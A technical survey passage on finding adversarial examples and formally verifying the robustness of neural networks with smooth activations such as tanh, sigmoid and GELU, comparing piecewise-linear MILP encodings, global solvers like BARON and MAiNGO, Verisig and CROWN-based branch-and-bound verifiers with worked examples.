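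*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) builds tighter enclosures from the shape of the curve. Where the curve is convex, lines between its points give the upper bound and tangents give the lower bound, and where it is concave, the roles are reversed. OVERT therefore splits the range wherever the curvature changes sign, then places the breakpoints to minimize the area between the bound and the curve. For a bound made of lines between points on the curve, the curve's slope at each breakpoint then equals the slope of the line through the two neighboring breakpoints. OVERT also moves both bounds slightly away from the curve to allow for rounding errors.

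### The number of pieces

On a piece of length h, a line that joins two points of the curve is off by at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative. Halving the pieces therefore divides the error bound by four. The table uses this formula with equal pieces on [−4, 4]:

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Pieces (binaries) for error 0.01 | Pieces (binaries) for error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
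| Sigmoid | 0.096 | 9 (4) | 28 (5) |
| SiLU | 0.50 | 20 (5) | 64 (6) |
| tanh | 0.77 | 25 (5) | 79 (7) |
| GELU | 0.80 | 26 (5) | 80 (7) |

The counts of binary variables are per neuron and assume a logarithmic encoding. A ReLU neuron needs one binary variable. If each piece had its own binary variable instead, a tanh neuron would need 25 or 79.

Fewer pieces are needed if their lengths can differ, because tanh is nearly straight around zero and nearly flat far from it. For an error of 0.01, 11 pieces are enough if their breakpoints are at ±0.44, ±0.765, ±1.105, ±1.53, ±2.18 and ±4. That is less than half the number of equal pieces needed, but it saves only one binary variable in a logarithmic encoding.

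Li and colleagues enclose the activation between two step functions instead of sloping lines. On each piece, an increasing activation stays between its values at the two ends. This is simple and suits the special-purpose hardware they target, but the gap between the step functions shrinks only in proportion to the step width h. For tanh, a guaranteed error of 0.01 on [−4, 4] takes 800 equal steps, which 10 binary variables can encode. GELU and SiLU decrease and then increase, so Li and colleagues write each as the difference of two increasing functions, which doubles the number of activation variables.

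### Errors in later layers

An error in one layer changes the inputs to the next. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, bound the effect one layer at a time. Let δₗ be the difference between the true and approximated outputs of layer l, and eₗ the error of its pieces. Then, for each neuron,

δₗ ≤ Λₗ · (|Wₗ| δₗ₋₁) + eₗ

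where |Wₗ| contains the absolute values of the weights and Λₗ is the activation's largest slope.

Suppose a tanh network has 100 neurons per layer and weights with an average size of 0.1, and the straight-line pieces differ from tanh by at most 0.01. The bound on the error in a neuron's output is then 0.01 after the first layer, 0.11 after the second and 1.11 after the third. Since tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, the third bound is almost useless. Lin, Yang and colleagues argue in *Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear Programming* that this accumulation of error makes approximation-based methods prone to fail on practical networks.

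Approximating the early layers more precisely limits how much error accumulates. With piece errors of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 in the three layers, the final bound falls to 0.03. A logarithmic encoding on [−4, 4] then needs eight, seven and five binaries per neuron, instead of five in every layer. However, the first layer now needs 249 pieces per neuron and a weight for every breakpoint.

The formula also tends to overestimate the error because, as Schwartz and colleagues note, it uses each activation's steepest slope and ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights. A MILP with a separate error variable for each neuron can account for some of this cancellation, because it multiplies each error by the next layer's signed weights.

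### Putting the pieces where they matter

The obvious objection is that precision brings back the combinatorial cost. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, measured this cost on a sigmoid network with six inputs and only three hidden neurons. The network predicts the position of a robot arm from its joint angles, and they wanted to prove that the prediction stays within a safe range. They enclosed the sigmoid in boxes of width p and passed the result to HySAT, a solver for logical combinations of linear constraints. All three of these runs proved the same range safe:

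| Box width p | Variables in the solver's encoding | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 30 s |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 96,116 s (27 hours) |

The extra precision was unnecessary here because the coarsest boxes were enough. Pulina and Tacchella therefore start with coarse boxes. If the solver finds a violation, they test it on the real network. They refine the boxes only if the violation is spurious, meaning the real network stays within the limit, by dividing p by 1.1 and trying again. The tightest range they proved safe took 11 rounds and about six seconds.

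This loop still refines every neuron equally. In the two-neuron example, refining one piece of one neuron is enough. With a budget of 0.95, the spurious candidate gives the second neuron an input of 0.8, which lies on the long piece from −1 to 1. Adding breakpoints at −0.5 and 0.5 raises the lower bound on the margin from −0.04 to 0.002, which proves that no attack exists. The first neuron needs no refinement because its input near the candidate is about 5.8, where tanh is almost flat.

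Small budgets also help, because they keep each neuron's input within a narrow range. A tanh neuron whose input varies by less than 0.32 needs only one piece, and so no binary variable, for an error of 0.01. For an error of 0.001, the limit is 0.10. Li and colleagues remove every piece that a neuron's input cannot reach, and fix a binary variable whenever its digit is the same for all the remaining pieces.

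Schwartz and colleagues decide in advance how many pieces each unit gets. For every unit, a dynamic program finds the smallest error possible with two pieces, three pieces and so on. They apply the layer formula above repeatedly to calculate how strongly each unit's error can affect the output. Choosing the numbers of pieces is then a knapsack problem, in which they minimize the weighted sum of the errors while keeping the total number of pieces within a limit.

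They tested this on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every unit learns its own smooth curve. With an average of five pieces per unit, the optimized allocation gave tighter output bounds than an equal allocation on 10 of 13 networks, for both input ranges. On the largest network, a weather model with 22,200 parameters, the width of the output range fell from 0.715 to 0.511 for the smaller input range. On a network for controlling a prosthetic, the width rose from 0.748 to 0.792, so the estimated weights can be misleading.

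Refinement can also adapt to the property being verified. Ladner and Althoff use sensitivity analysis to reduce the error neuron by neuron until the proof succeeds or the method reaches its iteration limit. Their method propagates sets through the network instead of solving a MILP, but the same kind of analysis could guide where to place the pieces. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduces a refinement loop for sigmoid and tanh because earlier verifiers enclosed each activation only once and could go no further if the proof failed.

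### Network sizes within reach

OVERT's main experiments combine ReLU controllers with smooth physics, such as the sine in a pendulum's equation. The task is to prove that the controlled system stays safe for a number of time steps. For a controller with three hidden layers of 25 neurons, OVERT proved safety over 15 steps in 79 seconds, while dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints, needed about three and a half hours. With layers of 100 neurons, OVERT took less than nine minutes to prove safety directly, but more than 18 hours to compute the full range of possible states.

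Sidrane and colleagues found that using more straight-line pieces to approximate the physics did not immediately make the MILP harder to solve, while binary variables from the network had a much larger effect. In a tanh controller, the pieces are in the network itself. They tested one with a single layer of 25 neurons, and the computed ranges closely matched simulations over 20 steps. They deliberately kept it small and did not expect the approach to scale as well as it does for ReLU networks.

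Li and colleagues tested their staircases on a sigmoid digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They increased the number of pieces per neuron from 2 to 64, using 100 images and ℓ∞ budgets from 0.02 to 0.18. The share of images with a definite answer approached 100% at every budget. They prove that fine enough pieces give a definite answer for any image whose lowest margin is not exactly zero, though margins closer to zero require finer pieces. Their theory covers GELU, but their experiments with smooth activations use only the sigmoid.

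Schwartz and colleagues scaled their method to a network with 22,200 parameters. On their next network, with 53,200 parameters, the MILP solver exceeded its 1,000-second limit for all but the smallest numbers of pieces. Their encoding writes each chain of pieces as a sum of ReLUs, so the number of binary variables grows in proportion to the number of pieces. They did not test a logarithmic encoding. Local attacks have handled networks more than 10,000 times as large, but without a guarantee.

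### Products and softmax in attention

Attention multiplies variables by each other, so its pieces have to cover more than one dimension. For a product uv with both factors between −1 and 1, one option is to divide the square of possible inputs into triangles and approximate the product with a flat surface on each. Keeping the error within 0.01 takes 200 triangles, and keeping it within 0.001 takes 2,048. The number of pieces grows in proportion to 1/error, compared with the square root of 1/error for a curve in one variable.

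Rewriting the product avoids the second dimension. The identity

uv = ((u + v)² − (u − v)²) / 4

leaves two squares, each a function of one variable. Ten pieces per square give an error of at most 0.01, with eight binaries in total. The triangles also need at least eight binaries, but they have 121 corner points with a weight each, compared with 22 breakpoints for the squares. OVERT uses a different identity, uv = exp(log u + log v), after shifting both factors so that they are positive. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) takes the direct route for controlled systems. It encloses functions of several variables in polyhedral sets and encodes these as a MILP together with the network.

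Softmax depends on all the scores in a row at once, but it also reduces to functions of one variable:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

A row of 16 scores needs 16 exponentials for the sum, one logarithm, and 16 more exponentials for the outputs. An attention head with 16 tokens has 16 such rows, for a total of 528 curves.

The products are far more numerous. If each token has query, key and value vectors of length 64, the head computes 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 products for the scores and another 16,384 to apply the softmax weights to the values. If the attacker can change every token, all of these products need straight-line pieces. At eight binaries each, the head would need about 262,000 binaries for an error of 0.01 per product, and the errors of 64 products would add up in each score. None of the experiments above includes an attention layer.

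## Exhaustive search with general global solvers

A local search can find an attack, but it can't prove that no attack exists or that the one it found is the smallest. Methods that use piecewise-linear pieces can give proofs, but only by working with an enclosure of the network. To prove the exact radius of a smooth network, or the lowest margin within a budget, a method has to account for every allowed input of the network itself. General global solvers do this for any function that can be written as a formula using operations they support.

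### Why enumeration fails

The simplest exhaustive method runs the network on every allowed input. A digit image has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶. A computer checking a billion billion images per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶.

Even a complete list of such images would not rule out attacks at the values in between. In the toy case with the quartic margin, the budget allows any input from −1.5 to 1.5. The margin is positive at both ends of this range, but the attacks lie between them.

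A grid search can prove that no attack exists if the slope of the margin has a known limit. In the two-neuron example, the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so the margin never changes faster than 4 + 1.5 × 4 = 10 per unit of input. With a budget of 0.95, the lowest margin is 0.0039, so a uniform grid needs about 2,400 points to rule out an attack between them. At the same spacing, two inputs would take about 6 million points and ten inputs about 10³⁴. Most of this work is unnecessary, because the margin is far above zero over most of the interval, where a much coarser grid would be enough.

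### Bounding, discarding and splitting

Spatial branch-and-bound works with boxes instead of points, and uses small boxes only where it needs them. BARON, SCIP and Gurobi all use this method, as *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* (2026) notes. The search starts with one box that contains all allowed inputs and repeats four steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box, usually by solving a convex relaxation.
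2. Look for a good candidate in the box, for example with a local solver, and keep the lowest margin found so far.
3. Discard the box if its lower bound shows that it cannot contain what the search is looking for.
4. Otherwise, split the box in two along one coordinate and put both halves back on the list.

The threshold in the third step depends on the problem. To decide whether any attack exists, the search can discard every box whose lower bound is zero or higher. To find the lowest margin, it discards boxes that cannot improve on the best candidate by more than a chosen tolerance. In the minimum-distance form, the search can discard a box if the margin is positive throughout it or if every input in it is farther away than the best attack found.

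Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GEAR* that the proof depends only on valid bounds and on checking each candidate. The local search and the splitting rule affect only the speed, so a poor local search cannot make the final answer wrong.

The cheapest bounds come from interval arithmetic. Since tanh is increasing, the output of a neuron lies between the values of tanh at the two ends of its input range. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron in the example receives values from −2 to 6 and the second receives values from −7 to 1. The margin is therefore at least

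tanh(−2) − 1.5 tanh(1) = −2.106

The full search takes five boxes:

| Box | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −2.106 | split |
| [−1, 0] | 0.529 | discarded |
| [0, 1] | −0.178 | split |
| [0, 0.5] | 2.106 | discarded |
| [0.5, 1] | −0.1431 | within 0.001 of the best attack |

A local search from the middle of the first box moves left and ends at x = −1 with a margin of 0.536. The bound for [−1, 0] then rules out an attack in that interval. A local search from the middle of [0, 1] moves right and finds the attack at x = 1, whose margin is −0.1424. The attacker could stop there, but bounding the last two boxes also proves that no input within the budget has a margin below −0.1431.

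With a budget of 0.95, the same procedure proves that no attack exists, again using five boxes. The smallest lower bound is 0.003, on the box [0.475, 0.95].

### Envelopes and McCormick relaxations

The first interval bound was loose because it combined the first neuron's lowest output, which occurs at x = −1, with the second neuron's highest output, which occurs at x = 1. No single input produces both. A relaxation that keeps track of x avoids this error.

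Such a relaxation starts from the envelopes of tanh over the neuron's input range [l, u]. The convex envelope is the highest convex function that stays on or below the curve, and the concave envelope is the lowest concave function that stays on or above it. *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (Schweidtmann and Mitsos, 2018) gives formulas for both. If u ≤ 0, tanh is convex on the range and is its own convex envelope. If l ≥ 0, tanh is concave on the range, and its convex envelope is the straight line between the curve's endpoints.

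If the range contains zero in its interior, the convex envelope follows tanh from l to a point c ≤ 0 and then a straight line from c to u. The line must touch the curve at c without crossing it, so its slope must equal the slope of tanh there:

1 − tanh²(c) = (tanh(u) − tanh(c)) / (u − c)

This equation has no closed-form solution, so Schweidtmann and Mitsos solve it with Newton's method for each new range. If the solution lies to the left of l, the envelope is the line from l to u. The concave envelope is the mirror image. The sigmoid needs no separate derivation, because it equals (1 + tanh(z/2))/2.

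For the first neuron in the example, with inputs from −2 to 6, the tangent point is c ≈ −1.305. For the second neuron, the concave envelope on [−7, 1] is a single straight line. Substituting both envelopes into the margin gives a convex function of x that never exceeds the true margin. Its minimum is at x = 1, where it equals the true margin of −0.1424. This proves that −0.1424 is the global minimum, so the search needs only the first box.

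McCormick relaxations extend this idea to a whole network by passing two functions of the input through each layer, a convex lower one and a concave upper one:

- **Weighted sums.** A positive weight multiplies the lower function of the incoming neuron to give a lower function of the sum. A negative weight multiplies the upper function.
- **Activations.** The envelopes of tanh are increasing, so applying the convex envelope to a neuron's lower input function gives a valid lower function for its output.
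- **Products.** For u in [u₁, u₂] and v in [v₁, v₂], the product uv is at least u₁v + v₁u − u₁v₁ and at least u₂v + v₂u − u₂v₂. Two similar planes bound it from above.

If both factors of a product range from −1 to 1, these planes allow any value from −1 to 1 at the center, where the true product is zero. Halving both ranges reduces the error at the center to a quarter. For an attention layer with thousands of products, the solver starts with an error like this for each one.

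The relaxation of a tanh network also weakens with depth. *Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks* (Witte, Lüthje and colleagues, 2025) plots relaxations of tanh networks with two inputs. With three hidden layers, the relaxations over the full input range were almost flat. The bounds on the inputs to later layers were so wide that they reached far into the regions where tanh levels off. When the input box had sides of 0.2 instead of 4, the relaxations followed the network much more closely.

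### How the number of boxes grows

Smaller boxes give better bounds, but their number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of n inputs once produces 2ⁿ boxes. Halving the range of each of two inputs ten times produces about a million boxes, which a computer can handle. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels just once produces about 10²³⁶ boxes, as many as there are two-valued images of that size. Branch-and-bound succeeds on an image only if it can discard nearly all of these boxes in large groups.

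Boxes near the margin's lowest point are especially hard to discard. The margin is nearly flat there, so a bound with even a small error may not separate one box from its neighbors. *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* describes the resulting cluster problem, in which the search visits many tiny boxes around the lowest point.

If the margin rises from its lowest point with the square of the distance, and the error of the bound is proportional to the width w of a box, the search cannot discard boxes within roughly √w of that point. For w = 0.01, that leaves on the order of ten boxes along each coordinate, or about 10ⁿ for n inputs. The error of McCormick relaxations typically shrinks with the square of the width, so the number of these boxes does not grow as they get smaller, but it can still be large when there are many inputs.

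An attacker who only wants to know whether an attack exists can discard a box once its lower bound on the margin is above zero, instead of waiting for the bound to reach the lowest margin. Crude bounds may be enough if the lowest margin is 2, but if it is 0.001, the bounds must be accurate to within 0.001 around the worst input.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

The solver can split the range of a neuron's input instead of the range of a pixel. If the input to a tanh neuron ranges from −3 to 3, splitting at 0 gives one case where tanh is convex and one where it is concave, and the relaxation is tighter in each. In an image classifier, a neuron in the first hidden layer may depend on all 784 pixels. Splitting its input range cuts the allowed region along a slanted plane, and approximating that cut by splitting pixel ranges could take very many splits.

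Splitting a ReLU neuron at zero makes it exactly linear on each side, so a search that splits only neurons finishes after finitely many splits. A tanh neuron stays curved after any number of splits, so splitting reduces the relaxation error but doesn't eliminate it. The solver therefore has to stop at some tolerance or once the bound is conclusive.

Whether it is better to split inputs or neurons depends on the network. If the network has two inputs and hundreds of neurons, splitting inputs keeps the search in two dimensions. Splitting neurons can take less computation when there are 784 inputs and a few neurons whose ranges are wide. A solver given the full-space formulation can split any variable, including the hidden ones, while a reduced-space solver normally splits only the inputs.

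### The 2018 comparison

Schweidtmann and Mitsos measured how much the choice of formulation matters. They trained a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 47 tanh neurons to imitate a standard test function with several local minima. They then searched for the network's lowest output, which is the same kind of problem as finding a network's lowest margin. Their solver, MAiNGO, uses McCormick relaxations and can work with either formulation.

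BARON, the solver used for comparison, had no tanh function, so tanh was rewritten with exponentials in four equivalent ways. Each run used one processor thread, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and a time limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). The table omits one of the four rewritings.

| Formulation | Solver and form of tanh | Time | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-space, 101 variables | BARON, 1 − 2/(e²ᶻ + 1) | 21 s | 1,223 |
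| Full-space, 101 variables | BARON, (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 1,727 s | 55,047 |
| Full-space, 101 variables | BARON, (1 − e⁻²ᶻ)/(1 + e⁻²ᶻ) | unfinished | 2,732,488 |
| Full-space, 101 variables | MAiNGO, envelopes | 84 s | 1 |
| Reduced-space, 2 variables | MAiNGO, 1 − 2/(e²ᶻ + 1) | 0.73 s | 933 |
| Reduced-space, 2 variables | MAiNGO, envelopes | 0.44 s | 207 |

With the same solver and envelopes, the full-space formulation took over 190 times as much CPU time as the reduced-space one. It needed only one iteration, so its 84 seconds went into processing a single large problem. The three BARON runs solved mathematically identical problems, but one took 21 seconds and another had not finished after 28 hours. BARON relaxes the pieces of a formula separately, so the way the user writes tanh affects how tight the relaxation is.

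This reduced-space formulation differs from the gray box that Parker and colleagues gave to IPOPT. MAiNGO does not split boxes on the neurons' values, but it still passes relaxations through every neuron's formula. For global solvers, Parker and colleagues suggest methods that compute linear bounds on networks.

Schweidtmann and Mitsos also varied the size of the network. MAiNGO solved networks with one hidden layer and up to 700 neurons in under 10 seconds. With 20 neurons per layer, its time grew roughly exponentially as they went from one layer to six. BARON was less predictable, failing to finish on networks with 60, 80, 240, 260 and 340 neurons but doing well on one with 700.

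Their hardest problem was a model of a chemical plant made of 14 networks with 10 to 20 neurons each. The reduced-space formulation had only five variables instead of 794, but no solver finished within 28 hours. MAiNGO ran almost 13 million iterations in its best run and was still far from a proof. BARON never improved its first lower bound. A small number of inputs therefore does not guarantee success when the relaxations have to pass through many networks and equations.

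### How current solvers treat tanh and the sigmoid

BARON still splits every formula into elementary operations and introduces an auxiliary variable for each intermediate result. Sahinidis (2026) explains in the *BARON User Manual* that the solver relaxes each operation, combines the results into linear inequalities and solves a linear program for each box. BARON also cuts away parts of each box that cannot contain a better solution, which keeps the search tree smaller.

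The activations BARON accepts depend on what the modeling software can pass to it. GAMS, a modeling system that distributes BARON, lists the supported functions as multiplication, division, exponentials, logarithms, powers and absolute values, which leaves out tanh. The interface code of COMANDO, a library for modeling energy systems, converts tanh to 1 − 2/(e²ᶻ + 1). This form was the fastest for BARON on the 47-neuron network, but on another problem in the 2018 study, with two networks that model compressors, BARON finished only with (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1). The sigmoid and SiLU need only an exponential and a division.

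Exact GELU is harder because it contains the error function, which BARON cannot handle according to AIMMS, another modeling system. A modeler can substitute the common tanh approximation, but then the proof applies to a slightly different network unless the original uses the same approximation.

Gurobi added tanh as a built-in operation in version 13.0, and its Python interface has helper functions for both tanh and the sigmoid. AMPL's interface to Gurobi has also recognized the sigmoid written as 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) since December 2025, according to AMPL's *GUROBI Changelog*. The solver represents a nonlinear formula as a tree of elementary operations. Gurobi's *Nonlinear Constraints* also describes a static piecewise-linear approximation for functions of one variable. If the solver finds no attack with that option, this does not prove that none exists for the true network.

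SCIP had no tanh function when Schweidtmann and Mitsos ran their tests in 2018, but users can write tanh with exponentials there too. *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) lists interfaces that pass trained networks directly to Gurobi and SCIP.

MAiNGO is the most specialized of the four solvers. RWTH Aachen, where it originated, provides the MeLOn toolbox, which loads trained feed-forward networks and supplies envelopes designed for them.

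Zhou and colleagues compared six global solvers, not including MAiNGO, with their own solver GEAR on 505 general nonlinear problems. Each solver had 180 seconds per problem. Gurobi proved a solution optimal on 401 problems, SCIP on 364 and BARON on 297. GEAR, which uses a GPU to bound many boxes at once with a technique from neural network verification, did so on 421. On 16 of those, all with exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms, none of the other six could prove a solution optimal. But GEAR solved no problem with more than 1,000 variables. Because the problems are standard optimization benchmarks, the results indicate how the solvers compare on nonlinear formulas but not how they would perform on attacks.

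### The largest networks and the slow part of the proof

The smooth networks that Witte and colleagues solved to proven optimality in 2025 had at most 120 hidden neurons. They used MAiNGO on tanh networks with two inputs, trained on the test function that Schweidtmann and Mitsos had used in 2018. One series had up to six hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the other had two hidden layers of up to 60. These networks are no larger than those of Schweidtmann and Mitsos, who tested the same depths as well as single-layer networks with 700 neurons.

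The main experiment replaced the envelope of tanh with the envelope of a whole neuron, including the weighted sum inside it. This relaxation is tighter for a single neuron. On the networks with six layers, it reduced the number of iterations by 3.4% and the time by 9.7%. On the networks with two layers of 60 neurons, it made the solver 34% faster.

Using the slopes of the relaxations to narrow the range of each intermediate result helped far more, cutting the time and the number of iterations by up to two orders of magnitude on the deepest networks. With this technique, the ordinary tanh envelope was faster than the envelope of the whole neuron, because the ordinary envelope let the solver also narrow the range of the weighted sum before applying tanh. Better bounds on the neurons' inputs thus mattered more than a better relaxation of each neuron.

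ReLU networks are hard for global solvers too, even though they have an exact MILP form. Lastruccio and colleagues describe optimization over them as often slow or intractable, and speed it up by a factor of 10 to 10,000 by pruning weights or neurons. An engineer who wants a fast model of a chemical process can accept the slightly less accurate network that results, but an attacker can't use it to prove anything about the original network, since the pruned one may have different adversarial examples.

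The solver usually finds the best solution early and spends most of its time proving that it is optimal. *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that MAiNGO's upper bound converged relatively quickly while its lower bound did not. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they added GEAR's components one at a time. An early version found an optimal solution on 471 of the 505 problems but could prove optimality on only 269. Adding the remaining components raised the number of proofs to 421 but produced optimal solutions on only seven more problems.

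Local solvers did well on the same benchmark. On 401 problems, Knitro found a solution that a global solver had proved optimal, although Knitro could not prove this itself. Sahinidis recommends that BARON's users run a local search from several starting points if they need a good solution quickly and do not need a guarantee. Local search is usually the better choice for an attacker who needs only one adversarial example. Exhaustive search is worthwhile when the result has to support a claim about all inputs.

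### Answers up to a tolerance

Some tools treat the attack as a logical formula instead of an optimization problem, and check whether any input satisfies the budget, the network's equations and m(x) ≤ 0. The solver dReal can do this for formulas with exponentials and other smooth functions. Like branch-and-bound, it splits the input region into boxes and uses interval bounds to discard those that cannot contain a solution.

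dReal accepts a small tolerance δ, and its two possible answers have different strengths. "Unsatisfiable" is a proof that no attack exists. "δ-satisfiable" means only that a solution exists once the constraints are relaxed by δ. In the two-neuron example with a budget of 0.95, the lowest margin is 0.0039. If δ is 0.01 and applies to the margin, the relaxed condition is m(x) ≤ 0.01. The input x = 0.95 satisfies it, so dReal may answer "δ-satisfiable" even though no attack exists. With δ = 0.001, it has to answer "unsatisfiable".

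*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) shows that an exact procedure exists for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the weights and the input limits. For deeper networks with rational weights, it proves the same result by assuming Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials. Allowing a tolerance makes the question decidable without the conjecture.

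A decidable problem can still take a long time to solve. dReal was far slower than OVERT in the controller test described earlier. Ivanov and colleagues considered dReach, a related tool for systems that change over time, but it could handle only a few dozen variables in their examples.

### Neurons as differential equations

Verisig takes a different route and turns the network itself into a system that changes over time. The slope of the sigmoid is a simple function of its value, σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with input z, let g(t) = σ(tz). Then

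g(0) = 0.5 and dg/dt = z g(1 − g)

At time t = 1, g equals σ(z), so solving this equation up to t = 1 gives the neuron's output. Tanh satisfies a similar equation. Each layer becomes one stage of the system, and all neurons in the layer evolve together.

The tool Flow* then tracks a whole set of inputs through the stages. At each stage, it computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible state. If the final region excludes all wrong outputs, no attack exists. If it includes some, either an attack exists or the region is too large, and the user has to split the starting set and try again.

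Ivanov and colleagues tested this on a controller with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons, which drives an underpowered car up a hill. They wanted to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They divided this range into 13 intervals and proved the property for 12 of them, which took about three hours in total. The proof failed for the interval from −0.6 to −0.59. When they ran the controller from −0.6, the reward was only 88, which confirmed that the property is false in that interval.

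A comparison of Verisig with the piecewise-linear approach used trained networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. The piecewise-linear approach enclosed each sigmoid with roughly 100 straight pieces, to match Verisig's precision, and solved the resulting MILP. This was faster than Verisig for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly because it repeats the same computation for each layer.

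This comparison favors Verisig in two ways. The MILP used one binary variable per piece, or 100 per neuron, while a logarithmic encoding would have needed about seven. Verisig also passed through each network just once, with a narrow range of inputs and no further splitting.

The splitting can bring back the exponential growth. In a second test, a tanh network with two layers of 20 neurons steered a quadrotor, whose state consists of three positions and three velocities. Ivanov and colleagues let two of the positions vary and fixed the other four values at zero. They divided each of the two ranges into four parts, which gave 16 boxes, and completed the proof for all of them in an average of 28 minutes per box. If all six values varied and each range needed four parts, there would be 4,096 boxes, and the proof would take about 80 days at the same average.

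## Exhaustive search with verifiers built for neural networks

General global solvers spend most of their time computing lower bounds. Verifiers built for neural networks use simpler bounds that require mostly matrix multiplications, so a GPU can compute them for many regions at once. For a single neuron, these bounds are looser than the envelopes described above, but they are so quick to compute that the verifier can split regions far more often.

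### Two lines per neuron

The leading verifiers build on CROWN, a method that encloses each activation between two straight lines. The choice of lines depends on the range [l, u] of the neuron's input. Since tanh is convex below zero and concave above it, there are three cases:

| Range | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 (all convex) | tangent at any point of the range | chord |
| l ≥ 0 (all concave) | chord | tangent at any point of the range |
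| l < 0 < u (mixed) | tangent at any point from l to c, or the chord if c < l | tangent at any point from d to u, or the chord if d > u |

The chord joins the two ends of the curve. The point c is the tangent point of the convex envelope described earlier, and d is the tangent point of the concave envelope. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, distinguish the same three cases for the sigmoid, which is also S-shaped.

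Both neurons in the two-neuron example are mixed when the budget is 1. The first neuron's lower line is the tangent at c ≈ −1.305, and the second neuron's upper line is the chord. This gives

- y₁ ≥ 0.2550z₁ − 0.5302
- y₂ ≤ 0.2202z₂ + 0.5414

### The backward pass

The verifier starts at the output, where the margin is y₁ − 1.5y₂, and works back to the input. A neuron with a positive coefficient gets its lower line, and a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its upper line:

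m ≥ (0.2550z₁ − 0.5302) − 1.5(0.2202z₂ + 0.5414)

Affine layers need no approximation. Substituting z₁ = 4x + 2 and z₂ = 4x − 3 gives

m(x) ≥ 0.159 − 0.301x

For x between −1 and 1, the right side is at least −0.142, which is the true minimum. Interval arithmetic gave only −2.106 on the same region, because it doesn't account for the first neuron's contribution of 1.020x partly cancelling the second neuron's −1.321x. With a budget of 0.95, one backward pass gives a lower bound of 0.0039, which proves that no attack exists, while the search with interval bounds needed five boxes.

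In a deeper network, the verifier repeats these two substitutions for every layer until it has a bound A·x + c in terms of the input alone. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε around x₀, the lowest value of this bound is

A·x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + c

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

The lines for a hidden neuron depend on its input range, which the verifier usually finds with another backward pass that starts at that neuron. The verifier therefore works through the layers from first to last. A loose range in an early layer loosens the lines there and widens the ranges in all later layers, so the bounds weaken with depth.

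Where the table allows a choice of tangent, every choice gives a valid bound on the margin, but some bounds are tighter than others. α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to adjust these choices together across the whole network. It can stop at any time because the current bound is always valid. König and colleagues instead tune two settings of the search for tangent points separately for each image. This improved the lower bound on the network's output by an average of 25% over the previous state of the art.

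### Splitting a curved neuron

If the lower bound is negative and no attack has turned up, the verifier splits a neuron's range and bounds each part, as in the branch-and-bound loop described earlier. How much a split helps depends on the activation. The table shows the largest gap between the curve and one of its lines (the upper line for ReLU and the lower line for tanh) as the range shrinks:

| Range | ReLU | tanh |
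|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0 to 0.75 | 0 | 0.04 |

One split at zero removes all of the error for ReLU but only a third of it for tanh. A verifier for smooth networks must therefore choose which neuron to split and where, and it may split the same neuron many times.

Narrowing the range improves the neuron's lines, but the backward pass still takes its minimum over all inputs, including those that put the neuron outside the new range. β-CROWN corrects for this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the part where z ≤ p, it adds β(z − p) to the margin. This term is never positive there, so any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. The verifier adjusts β together with the tangent points.

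### How GenBaB chooses its splits

GenBaB extends this search from ReLU to general nonlinear functions. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as part of α,β-CROWN, which has won the annual verifier competition every year from 2023 to 2026. GenBaB first tries to prove the property without splitting. If that fails, it runs the branch-and-bound loop on a pool of subproblems, each defined by a set of neuron ranges. The GPU processes as many subproblems at once as its memory allows.

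The midpoint of a neuron's input range is often a poor place to split it. For a tanh neuron with a range from −2 to 6, the midpoint is 2, where the curve is already almost flat, so nearly all the bending stays in the left part. GenBaB instead splits at the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. It computes this point in advance for a fine grid of ranges and stores the results in a table, then looks up the closest range during verification. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, 82 seconds for a GELU network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and one table serves every image tested on that network.

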